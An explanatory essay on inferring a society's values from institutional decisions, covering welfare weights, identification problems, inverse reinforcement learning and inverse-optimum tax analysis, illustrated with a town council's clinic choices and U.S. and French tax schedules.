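# Why institutional records fit many social objectives: values, beliefs, constraints and bargaining

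## Reading a society's aims from what its institutions do

An institutional record is the set of an institution's decisions that outsiders can see, such as tax schedules, budgets, rulings, tariffs and eligibility lists. Economists and policy analysts sometimes infer a social objective from such a record, meaning a ranking of outcomes that the institution is supposed to pursue on a society's behalf. The inference is hard because officials' decisions also depend on what they believed, what they could afford or build, and who had the power to decide.

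If a town council has money for one new clinic and builds it in the northern district, its choice could have several explanations. The council may value northerners more than southerners. It may value everyone equally but believe that illness is worse in the north. It may have preferred the south but found a usable site only in the north. Or the northern members may have held the deciding votes and used them for their own district, whatever anyone thought about need. Each explanation fits the same decision, so minutes that record only the decision don't show whether the town puts northerners first.

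The same ambiguity arises wherever officials ration something. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, raise it for welfare benefits and university admissions. Officials may give some people priority because they expect them to benefit most, or because they favour them regardless of benefit. The difference matters because people who agree about who benefits most can still disagree about whose benefit should count for more. Two residents who share the same values could use a health survey to settle a dispute over the clinic, but not if they disagree about how much a southerner's health is worth.

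### The general model

A single formula can hold all four explanations. The institution picks, from the options open to it, the option *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ θᵢ · wᵢ · E_b[uᵢ(a)], with *a* in C

For each group, the formula multiplies the benefit the institution expects the group to get from the option by how much the institution values that group's benefit and by the group's power over the decision. It then adds up the results.

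- C is the feasible set, the options that technology, money, law and administrative capacity leave open. For the council it contains "north" and "south", or only "north" if the south has no site.
- uᵢ(a) is the effect of option *a* on group *i*, say in years of healthy life.
- E_b is the expected value of that effect under the institution's beliefs, *b*. The council acts on what it thinks the clinic will do, and it may be wrong.
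- wᵢ is the welfare weight: how much the objective values one more unit of income or well-being for group *i*, relative to others.
- θᵢ is bargaining power, the group's ability to pull a joint decision towards its own interests, whatever anyone thinks it deserves.

Only the ratios between welfare weights matter. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) define a person's weight as the value society puts on an additional dollar of consumption for that person, and note that the weights are fixed only up to a multiplicative constant. If the council doubled every resident's weight, it would still build in the same place.

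The record shows only *a*. An outsider has to find the rest elsewhere or assume it. The table below gives invented numbers for five councils, each with northern (N) and southern (S) residents. For simplicity, each clinic helps only its own district.

| What drives the decision | Power, N : S | Welfare weight, N : S | Believed benefit in healthy years, N : S | Southern site usable? | Total for north : south |
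|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 100 : 100 | yes | 300 : 100 |
| Beliefs | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 300 : 100 | yes | 300 : 100 |
| Votes | 3 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 100 : 100 | yes | 300 : 100 |
| Site | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 100 : 100 | no | 100 : none |
| Beliefs that outweigh contrary values | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 600 : 100 | yes | 600 : 200 |

All five councils build in the north. The council in the bottom row does so even though it values southerners twice as much as northerners, because it thinks a northern clinic would do six times as much good. So we can't tell from the decision alone even which group a council values more. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about a programme that serves poor households first. If everyone gains equally from the programme, that rule implies a higher welfare weight on the poor. If the poor gain more, the rule is compatible with equal weights, and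 if they gain much more, it is compatible with a higher weight on the rich.

Much of the economic work on welfare weights omits θ. Saez and Stantcheva take society's preferences as given and set aside how politics produces them. Björkegren and colleagues fit a model that multiplies a household's gain by its welfare weight and adds an error term. The error term can absorb mistakes in the allocation, but the model has no separate term for influence. Where influence did shape the decision, an analyst using such a model will count some of that influence as value.

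*The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2024) separates the two. In its theory, each person has a view of how the government should value other people's welfare, and the social objective combines these views according to each group's political weight. Power therefore gives a group's views about everyone more influence, whereas in the clinic formula it gives the group's own benefit more weight. The simpler clinic formula is enough to show the problem, because θ and w enter it as a product and nobody can recover two numbers from their product alone.

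### Equivalent explanations and the assumptions that separate them

Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same record. Someone who sees only the clinic's location can't tell whether the council favours northerners or thinks they are sicker.

The identified set is the set of all objectives consistent with the record under the stated assumptions. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of the field's terms, treats ordinary identification as the special case in which the set has one member. For the clinic, the unknown is the ratio of the northern welfare weight to the southern one. With no assumptions about beliefs, power or sites, every positive ratio is in the set, because some belief or balance of votes can always make that ratio consistent with the record.

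An auxiliary assumption is a claim about beliefs, constraints or power that an analyst needs before a record can be evidence about values. Suppose the analyst assumes that both sites were usable, that both districts had equal power, and that the council expected a northern clinic to do between one and two times as much good as a southern one. The council must then have given the north at least half as much weight as the south, or it would have built in the south. If the analyst assumes instead that the council expected equal benefits, the council must have given the north at least as much weight as the south. The clinic is the same in both calculations, so the narrower range of possible weights comes entirely from the assumption about beliefs.

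Other kinds of data have the same limitation. Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in a purely experimental setting, where researchers routinely assume away problems such as measurement error and people dropping out of the study. Studies differ in how much their conclusions depend on assumptions and in how believable those assumptions are. Stronger assumptions yield more powerful conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. For example, "the council weighs northerners at least as heavily as southerners" is a more useful finding than "at least half as heavily", but it depends on a claim about the councillors' beliefs that a sceptic could easily reject.

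### Why a longer record may not help

One clinic is a tiny sample, so suppose the council goes on to site many more. Both districts always have a usable site, and everyone knows how many patients each clinic would serve, a number that varies from case to case. The council tends to build in the north when there is at least one northern patient for every three southern ones, with some exceptions because members miss votes and clerks make mistakes.

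After twenty decisions, an analyst might place the council's switching point anywhere between one northern patient for every two southerners and one for every five. After two thousand, the analyst could place it very close to one for every three. The early imprecision was sampling error, which comes from seeing only some of the decisions that the same process would generate. More decisions of the same kind reduce it.

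The analyst now knows that the council's decisions count each northern patient three times as much as each southern patient. This factor of three is the product of three north-to-south ratios: power, welfare weight and believed benefit per patient. It could result from a threefold welfare weight with equal power and equal believed benefits, or from threefold power with the other two equal. It could also result if power were equal and northern patients had half the welfare weight of southern patients, but the council believed they gained six times as much. These councils would make the same decisions in all two thousand cases and in the next two thousand, so the analyst cannot identify the welfare weight from this record, however long it grows.

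In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a quantity computed from a model's unknowns as identifiable if all observationally equivalent versions of the model assign it the same value. The product is identifiable here because it equals three in every version, but none of its three factors is identifiable.

The distinction goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949. He proposed asking what would still be in doubt if the analyst had perfect knowledge of the process that generates the observations. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that the remedies are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. For the council, a different kind of data might be a medical study of how much patients in each district gain, together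 with evidence that councillors had read it. A change in the voting rules that ended the northern members' control but left needs and opinions as they were would help to separate θ from w.

### What people want the answer for

One reason to infer a policy's aims is to audit it. The rules by which a programme selects its beneficiaries are often public, but the priorities behind them are not, and even a stated rationale can be hard to verify. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that officials could check a policy's implied values before adopting it. Outsiders could do the same without the officials' permission. A local charity, for example, might audit a proposed vaccine allocation and bring the results to a public hearing. Because people can use an audit to accuse officials or to clear them, its auxiliary assumptions are more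 than a technical matter. Southerners who accuse the council of favouritism would be wrong if it simply believed the north was sicker.

Another purpose is to supply weights for cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money. OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* describes a project that gives one person €200 and costs another €100. The conventional method weights both people equally, so the project passes with a net gain of €100. If the loser's euros count for more than twice the winner's, the project fails. Taking distribution into account therefore requires a weight for each person, and analysts typically argue for inferring these weights from what accountable governments have already done, usually from the income tax. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, does this for the United States with the inverse-optimum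 method, which treats an observed policy as optimal and solves for the welfare weights that would make it so.

Governments can also write their weights down in advance. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells analysts who apply welfare weights to divide the national median income by the median income of the affected group and raise the result to the power of 1.3. The exponent comes from a review of international evidence and measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5. If the loser in the OECD's example belonged to that group and the winner's group had the median income, the €100 loss would count as roughly €246 and the project would fail.

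Analysts who infer welfare weights from past decisions risk mistaking the effects of voting power for social values, a risk that openly chosen weights avoid. Suppose the council's threefold tilt came entirely from the northern members' votes, but an analyst takes it for a welfare weight and uses it to appraise the next bus route. The official calculation would then count northern passengers triple only because of their council members' voting strength. The same worry applies to more recent proposals to train AI systems on law, which appeal partly because law could give those systems a source of social values.

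### Whose values?

In the formula, w belongs to whoever is deciding, so even a perfect inference from the record would recover only the objective the institution acts on. The people it governs may hold different values. For example, most of the town's residents, including northerners, might think the south should have had the clinic.

A government can leave open whose view of social welfare it means to follow. HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* raises this problem in its advice on the social discount rate, the rate at which appraisals mark down future costs and benefits. It says that a government could in theory derive the rate from its own social objective if it had specified that objective explicitly, had settled on what basis to put numbers to it, and had detailed evidence for those numbers. The review argues that none of these conditions holds. On the second,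 it asks whether social welfare should aggregate citizens' own preferences or follow a "Government House" view of what is best for society, and it warns that the two may lead to different figures.

Founding documents are not a reliable guide to a society's aims either. The United States Constitution refers to the "general Welfare", but Manski (2025) holds in *What is the General Welfare?* that researchers cannot definitively establish what the framers meant by this.

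The practical course is to measure people's values separately and compare them with those inferred from the institution's choices. Björkegren and colleagues did this for PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico launched in 1997, by surveying Mexican residents in 2023. The residents' answers broadly matched the values the researchers had inferred from the programme's ranking of households. The clear exception was that residents favoured indigenous households, while the researchers found no extra weight on these households as such in the ranking. The programme did rank indigenous households higher, but the researchers could attribute this to their larger gains from the transfers. The survey took place more than two decades after the launch, so it cannot show what Mexicans wanted when officials designed the ranking.

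## Why inverse reinforcement learning finds many objectives for one record

Computer scientists work on the same inference in a stricter setting. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number that scores each step, and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it partly for teaching machines by example and partly for working out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Most of the theorems below assume a single decision-maker in an environment that the analyst understands completely. An analyst of a real institution cannot assume both, and so should expect at least as much ambiguity as remains in these theorems.

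### A clinic in three conditions

Suppose the town now has its clinic, and each year the council decides whether to pay for repairs. The building has three possible states: sound, worn and shut. The council has two actions, "repair" and "leave". Repairs make the building sound by the next year, whatever its condition. If the council leaves it, a sound building becomes worn, a worn one shuts and a shut one stays shut. These rules are the transitions. The reward for a year is 10 points if the clinic is sound, 8 if it is worn and 0 if it is shut. Paying for repairs subtracts 4 points from that year's reward. A policy assigns an action to each state.

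The council counts next year's points at half the value of this year's (a discount factor, γ, of 0.5). Its best policy is to leave a sound clinic alone and repair a worn or shut one. Starting from a sound clinic, this earns 10 points, then 4, then 10 and so on, which adds up to 16 after discounting. The discounted sum is 12 from a worn clinic and 4 from a shut one. Computer scientists call these sums the values of the states. In every state, taking the other action for one year would lower the sum by 2 points. For example, if the council leaves a worn clinic alone, it gets 8 points now plus half of the shut clinic's 4, which makes 10 instead of 12.

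Suppose an analyst knows all of this except the reward, and watches the council for many years to infer it.

### Indifference fits everything

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the council's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any constant reward has the same effect. Ng and Russell used the word "degeneracy" for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal.

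A reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good, is an implausible explanation of a skilled driver's behavior but a more plausible one of an institution's. An office may renew last year's eligibility list because nobody there cares enough to change it, and its record looks the same as that of an office whose staff believe in the list.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but only by assuming that the decisions were clear-cut. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats an objection to such methods: real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the analyst's description always omits something the demonstrator cared about. For a court, the method would favour objectives under which the ruling was clearly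 better than the alternatives, even if the judges split five to four.

### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Zero at least looks suspicious. Other wrong rewards look perfectly sensible. Give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This operation is known as potential-based shaping. Engineers add extra rewards to speed up a machine's learning, but they want to be sure that the machine still learns the right behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that it does when the extra rewards take this form.

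For the clinic, one choice of potentials is 20 for sound, 12 for worn and 0 for shut. Repairing a worn clinic originally earned 4 points and leads to a sound one, so it now earns 4 + 0.5 × 20 − 12 = 2. Leaving it alone originally earned 8 points and leads to a shut one, so it now earns 8 + 0.5 × 0 − 12 = −4. The table lists all the new rewards, along with a second choice of potentials.

| Condition | Action | Next year | Original reward | Reward with Φ = 20, 12, 0 | Reward with Φ = 12, 8, 0 |
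|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | leave | worn | 10 | −4 | 2 |
| Sound | repair | sound | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Worn | leave | shut | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Worn | repair | sound | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shut | leave | shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut | repair | sound | −4 | 6 | 2 |

With potentials of 20, 12 and 0, the council seems to prefer a shut clinic to a sound one. With potentials of 12, 8 and 0, it gets 2 points for doing what it always does and nothing otherwise, whatever state the building is in. Yet the best policy is the same for all three rewards, and the other action is still exactly 2 points worse in every state.

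The additions cancel because each move takes away the potential that the previous move added. Over the whole future, only the potential of the starting state remains. With potentials of 20, 12 and 0, every plan that starts from a sound building loses 20 points, so the order of the plans does not change.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Suppose the council got a bonus of 4 for every repair, so that repairs were in effect free. It would then repair even a sound building, which would contradict the record. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a robotics example from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride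 in circles. A reward based on potentials would have subtracted those points when it rode away.

Governments do something like shaping when they pay for progress. One ministry might reward hospitals for being good, while another might reward them for improving and take money back when they get worse. If the two schemes differ only by a set of potentials, hospitals will behave identically under both, and an analyst who sees only that behaviour can't tell whether they are being rewarded for being good or for improving.

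### One free number per state

The council in this example has so far never deviated from its policy. Real councils do, and their deviations help the analyst. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that perfectly consistent behaviour shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the alternatives. Occasional lapses can show this too, if they are rarer when more is at stake.

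The standard model of such lapses is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus, weighted by λ, for unpredictable behaviour. The odds of choosing one action over another then depend on the gap between their discounted totals, divided by λ. With λ = 1 and a gap of 2, the council takes its usual action in about 88% of years. An analyst can work back from the 88% to the gap only if they know λ. If λ were 2, the same 88% would mean a gap of 4, so the analyst can't tell from the record whether the council is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

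Cao and colleagues worked out what remains unknown even when the analyst knows λ, the discount factor and the transitions, and has seen enough to know exactly how often the council takes each action in each state. They write π(a|s) for that frequency and T(s′|s,a) for the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*. For any values v(s) that the analyst cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward gives the states those values and produces the observed behaviour:

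r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

The sum runs over the possible next states. Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. The clinic has three states and two actions, so there are six rewards to find. In each state, the frequencies of "repair" and "leave" must add up to one, so the record supplies one independent frequency per state, or three in total. That leaves three numbers undetermined, which are the values of the states. All three reward functions in the table produce the 88% pattern.

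Analysts often fill in the missing state values without noticing. If they give every state the same value, they get, up to a constant, the reward that favours whatever the council usually does. This assumes that the council never looks beyond the current year, and Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods rely tacitly on that assumption. It matters for governments because a finance ministry that cuts spending may dislike the spending or may fear next decade's debt, and those explanations differ in the value they give to future states.

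Theorems from 2025 and 2026 extend this picture without changing its main conclusions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and shows that behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and up to its values on events that never happen. The second limit matters for institutions because a legislature that has never faced a war leaves no evidence of how it would weigh wartime liberties. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that neither a longer record nor a better estimator can remove the ambiguity.

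Analysts can adopt a convention, such as that leaving the building alone earns zero in every condition. Exactly one reward then fits, under which a repair earns −1 when the clinic is sound and 3 when it is worn or shut. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that such a convention selects one representative from a class of equivalent rewards. The council in the example gets 8 points from having a worn clinic open, which cannot be inferred from the representative reward.

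### When the choice of reward matters

Ambiguity about the reward often doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, someone who only wants to forecast next year's repairs can use any reward in the table.

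Rewards that fit the same record can predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose that, with a better roof, a worn clinic stays worn instead of shutting if the council leaves it alone. Under the original reward, the council should now stop repairing it, because 8 points a year for ever is worth 16 and a repair leads to 13 at best. An analyst who had chosen either of the shaped rewards, and attached its numbers to the same conditions and actions, would predict that repairs will continue. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if a reward can depend on the state that follows an action, a learnt reward that fits the old environment perfectly may take any values for the actions whose consequences have changed.

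Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to old decisions may fail under the new policy. Weights inferred from a government's past choices may fail in the same way when applied to a new kind of project, because the project is a new environment. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward, provided the reward stays the same in all of them.

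### When the way of planning is unknown too

All of this assumes that the council chooses well, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns an agent's reward into its behaviour, including its biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. The analyst has to infer the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

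At least these pairs fit the council's record:

- The council wants a working clinic and plans well.
- The council wants the clinic to fail, with every reward reversed in sign, and plans perversely, so that it always picks what is worst by its own lights.
- The council wants nothing and follows a rule book.
- The council wants only to do whatever it usually does, and looks no further than this year.

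Many other explanations fall between these. The council might want a working clinic but overestimate how fast buildings decay, or it might care only a little about the clinic but strongly fear bad press.

Most people would rightly reject the perverse council at once. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what justifies rejecting it, and test whether a preference for simplicity is enough. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program already contains what is needed to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The program for the rule-book pair is barely longer than that minimum. The perverse pair is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so its program is about as short as the sensible pair's.

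A realistic pair probably needs a longer program than the rule book, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with indirect evidence, such as systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explain the same conduct. They also admit that program length depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. The argument about minus signs requires only a language that can express the reversal briefly, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether the council supports or opposes the clinic.

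Their poker example makes the reversal more plausible. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and infer from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that his hand is stronger. These aims are opposites, but calling is reasonable in both cases. Political decisions are often ambiguous in the same way. A government may cap rents because it wants more affordable homes and believes the cap will provide them, or because it wants less building and believes the cap will discourage developers.

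### What the replies require

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. People must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which they did not get from watching behaviour. One way to use such assumptions is to examine how a decision was reached. If Alice's reasoning starts from the cards, she is after the money. For a council, the analyst could examine its working papers, but would have to trust that a spreadsheet column headed "need" measures need.

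Another reply is to learn the biases from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to do in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an early version of this work assumes that the planner is close to noisily rational and that researchers can train a model of the planner on examples where they already know the reward. For a council, the analyst might start with purchases where the aim is hardly in dispute, such as buying identical electricity as cheaply as possible. If the council regularly overpays because it trusts old suppliers, the analyst could allow for that habit when studying its clinics. But this assumes that the council really was trying to buy electricity cheaply. It also works only if the council makes the same mistakes in both areas, and the officials who buy electricity may never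 meet the members who ration health care.

Biases can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers an agent choosing between two prizes near a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever prize it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals that it prefers that one. Similarly, outsiders can infer which projects a council most wants from the money it wastes on hopeless grant applications, as long as they know that it applies because it is over-optimistic and not for some other reason, such as an obligation to apply.

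*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions for how wrong each standard model of planning can be before the analyst's answer is wrong too. These conditions help someone who already has a fair idea of how an institution departs from the model, but they can't provide that idea.

### What institutions add

In the theorems about shaping and free values, the analyst and the agent agree about the transitions, meaning what each action leads to. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes the transitions part of the model that links reward to behaviour, and for an institution the relevant transitions are the ones its members believe in. Suppose the council thinks that a worn clinic will shut if left alone, while the analyst thinks it will stay worn. The analyst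 will then see the repairs as a waste. To explain them without changing the other rewards, the analyst has to add at least 3 points to the council's reward for each repair of a worn building. The analyst would conclude that the council values repairs in themselves, when it only wants to keep the clinic open.

The theorems also assume that the analyst can list the available actions. The analyst can't infer the council's priorities from its building in the north if the south has no site, or from its leaving a sound clinic alone if its only money is a ministry grant for repairing damaged buildings. Some researchers try to infer such constraints along with the reward, which adds another unknown to an already underdetermined problem.

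The record may also not come from a single agent. In 12% of the years when the clinic is worn, the council leaves it alone. These may be lapses by a council with a single aim, or years in which an opposing party held the majority and did what it intended. If control passes between the parties at random, the frequencies are the same in both cases. The theorem by Cao and colleagues guarantees that some reward fits any pattern of behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs, including this one, so finding a reward that fits is no evidence that the council has an objective. The reward may be only an as-if objective, one that reproduces the record although nobody holds it.

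Several decision-makers may also respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a follower that chooses its best response to another player. The paper seeks only a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true reward, but finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be too little even for that. If the health ministry has always offered a council the same grant on the same terms, an analyst can see from the record how the council responds to those terms, but may be unable to work out how it would respond to others.

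## Tax schedules: one rate, many pairs of values and beliefs

Income tax is one of the better places to look for a government's values. Governments publish the rates, voters argue about them at elections, and tax returns show how many people each rate affects. Economists also have a detailed theory of which schedule a government should choose, given its welfare weights and its beliefs about how taxpayers will respond. The inverse-optimum method uses this theory to infer the welfare weights from the schedule, but it needs an assumption about how the government expected taxpayers to respond.

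### What a top tax rate reveals

Around 2010, Americans in the highest tax bracket paid about 42.5 cents in tax on each extra dollar they earned, counting federal, state and sales taxes. Suppose the bracket starts at $400,000 and the average income in it is $1.2 million, which is close to the figures for the top 1% at the time. Now suppose the government raises the rate by one percentage point. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, split the effects of such a change into three:

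- The average taxpayer in the bracket pays one cent more on each of the $800,000 above the threshold, which brings in $8,000.
- Those taxpayers are $8,000 worse off. If the government values a dollar in their hands at *g* times a dollar of public money, it counts this loss as 8,000 × *g*.
- Taxpayers report less income, because they work less or find ways to avoid tax. The share they keep of an extra dollar falls from 57.5 to 56.5 cents, or by about 1.7%. The elasticity of taxable income, *e*, is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept changes by 1%. If *e* is 0.25, the average taxpayer reports about $5,200 less, and the government loses 42.5% of that, or about $2,200.

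Earning less in response adds almost nothing to the taxpayers' loss. They were free to choose how much to work, so the last bit of pay they give up was only just worth the effort of earning it.

If 42.5% is the best rate by the government's standards, a small change in it must bring no net gain or loss. The $8,000 must therefore equal $8,000 × *g* plus the $2,200, which makes *g* about 0.72. The government would want to raise the rate if *g* were lower and cut it if *g* were higher.

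The same calculation with letters in place of the numbers gives the top-rate formula:

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

Here τ is the top rate and *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top. The value of *a* is the average income in the bracket divided by the average amount above the threshold, which is 1.2 million / 0.8 million = 1.5 in the example. A lower *a* means a thicker tail, so a higher rate taxes more income far above the threshold.

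Analysts can measure τ and *a*. Rearranging the formula shows what these tell them about the other two numbers:

(1 − g) / e = a·τ / (1 − τ)

For the American figures, the right-hand side is about 1.11. The rate determines only this ratio, so every pair of *g* and *e* that gives this ratio fits equally well.

| Believed elasticity, e | Weight on top earners, g | A government that would choose 42.5% |
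|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | Values top earners' dollars almost as much as public money, and thinks that taxes hardly discourage them |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | Values their dollars somewhat less, and expects a modest response |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | Values their dollars at less than half, and expects a substantial response |
| 0.90 | 0 | Gives their dollars no value, but thinks that a higher rate would raise no more money |

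A government that cares nothing for the rich and one that barely wants to redistribute could therefore set the same rate. A 2012 survey by Saez, Slemrod and Giertz put the best estimates of the elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40, which would narrow the range of *g* to between 0.56 and 0.87. But those estimates measure how taxpayers actually respond, whereas the formula uses the response that the government expected.

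### American tax rates from 1979 to 2010

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, extended the calculation to the whole federal income tax schedule, for each year from 1979 to 2010. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the economy, publishes average incomes for eight income groups, and they fitted a smooth curve to these. They took tax rates from TAXSIM, a tax calculator, treating every household as a couple with two children. With an assumed elasticity, they could then calculate the average weight on everyone above a given income *y*:

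average weight above y = 1 − e · α(y) · T′(y) / (1 − T′(y))

T′(y) is the tax rate on an extra dollar at that income, and α(y) is the equivalent of *a* for lower incomes. Comparing these averages gives the weight at each income. For example, if the average weight is 0.8 for the top 10% of earners and 0.6 for the top 1%, the average for those in the top 10% but below the top 1% must be about 0.82. Lockwood and Weinzierl scaled the weights so that the population average was 1.

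With an elasticity of 0.3, the inferred weight on the top 1% was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, far higher than economists usually assume. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, a dollar for the average member of the top 1% in 2007 was worth 3.9% of a dollar for the median family. The inferred weights were also nearly equal for everyone up to the 80th percentile, whereas the usual assumption would give someone with an income of $60,000 a third of the weight of someone with $20,000.

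A higher believed elasticity would lower the top weight, but only gradually. At an elasticity of 0.6, the weight was still above 0.4 in 2010. Lockwood and Weinzierl needed elasticities from about 1.0 to more than 1.4 to bring it close to zero in the years after 1986. These exceed the 0.90 in the table because Lockwood and Weinzierl counted only federal income tax, which makes the top rate lower.

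The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earnings from 50% to 28%. In the top-rate formula, with *a* at 1.5 and *e* at 0.3, this cut raises *g*, the inferred weight on high earners, from 0.55 to more than 0.8. The cut is also consistent with *g* staying at 0.55 and the believed elasticity rising from 0.3 to about 0.77. Some experts at the time would have supported that belief. An influential 1987 study by Lawrence Lindsey estimated elasticities above 1.5 for high earners. Later research lowered these estimates, partly because high earners had moved income between years without earning less overall. The CBO's published estimates never went above 0.4.

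Values and beliefs may also have stayed the same. Before 1986, deductions may have meant that many high earners faced an effective rate below the official 50%. The reform removed some deductions as it cut the rate, so the new tax may have been a better design based on the same judgements.

### A dilemma with three parts

The years after 1986 left Lockwood and Weinzierl with what they call a "trilemma". At most two of these claims can be true:

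- The tax schedule reflects the public's values, despite flaws in the political system.
- The public, or its representatives, believed in an elasticity within the usual range, up to about 0.4.
- The public gives very little weight to extra income for the highest earners, as economists usually assume.

If the schedule reflects what Americans want, and their beliefs about the elasticity are ordinary, then they value rich people's income far more than economists assume. If they instead give that income the usual low weight, they must believe the elasticity is 1 or more. If both the usual weights and the usual elasticities are right, the schedule doesn't reflect what the public wants.

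That last possibility is plausible. *Quantifying Preferences* (2021) points out that real tax systems come out of a political process and are likely to combine voters' self-interest, their taste for fairness and their beliefs about what taxation costs. Lockwood and Weinzierl reply that the top rate is often a major issue in presidential elections, which makes it harder for a narrow group to set it quietly. They add that if such a group did set it, the inferred weights would still be a useful measure of how far the group had moved policy.

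They looked for surveys that could settle the matter but found none that measured how large an elasticity the public believed in. On values, a substantial majority of Americans consistently told Gallup from 1992 to 2014 that upper-income people paid too little tax. In another survey, only about 35% of respondents thought politics reflected the interests of average citizens. Together, these results suggest that the schedule gives the rich more weight than the public would.

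Lockwood and Weinzierl then tested how firm the Gallup answers were. They randomly divided 200 people recruited online into four groups. One group answered the Gallup question unchanged. The other three first saw figures on the income distribution, on how much federal income tax each fifth of households paid, or on both. Among those who saw the tax figures, far fewer said that the rich paid too little. Perhaps the public is content with the schedule once it knows who pays what, in which case the high weights could be genuine. But each group had only about 50 people, and a chart of who pays the most tax may itself make people more sympathetic to those who pay it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the Gallup majority, but it doesn't show what better-informed Americans would want.

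### Negative weights in France

In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005) applied the method to France and got a stranger result. They used a 1995 household survey and EUROMOD, a computer model of European tax and benefit rules. They tried labour supply elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5 because French estimates were between 0.1 and 0.2 for men and averaged 0.5 for married women. They also counted taxes with and without health insurance contributions, since workers pay a nearly constant share of their wages but all get roughly the same cover.

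At an elasticity of 0.1, the weights were positive and fell as income rose. At 0.5, with the contributions included, the weights on about the richest 5% of single workers were negative. A government with such weights would welcome a loss to these people even if nobody else received the money. In the top-rate formula, *g* is negative when the tax rate is above 1/(1 + a·e), the rate that raises the most revenue. Above that rate, a tax cut would leave the rich better off and also raise revenue.

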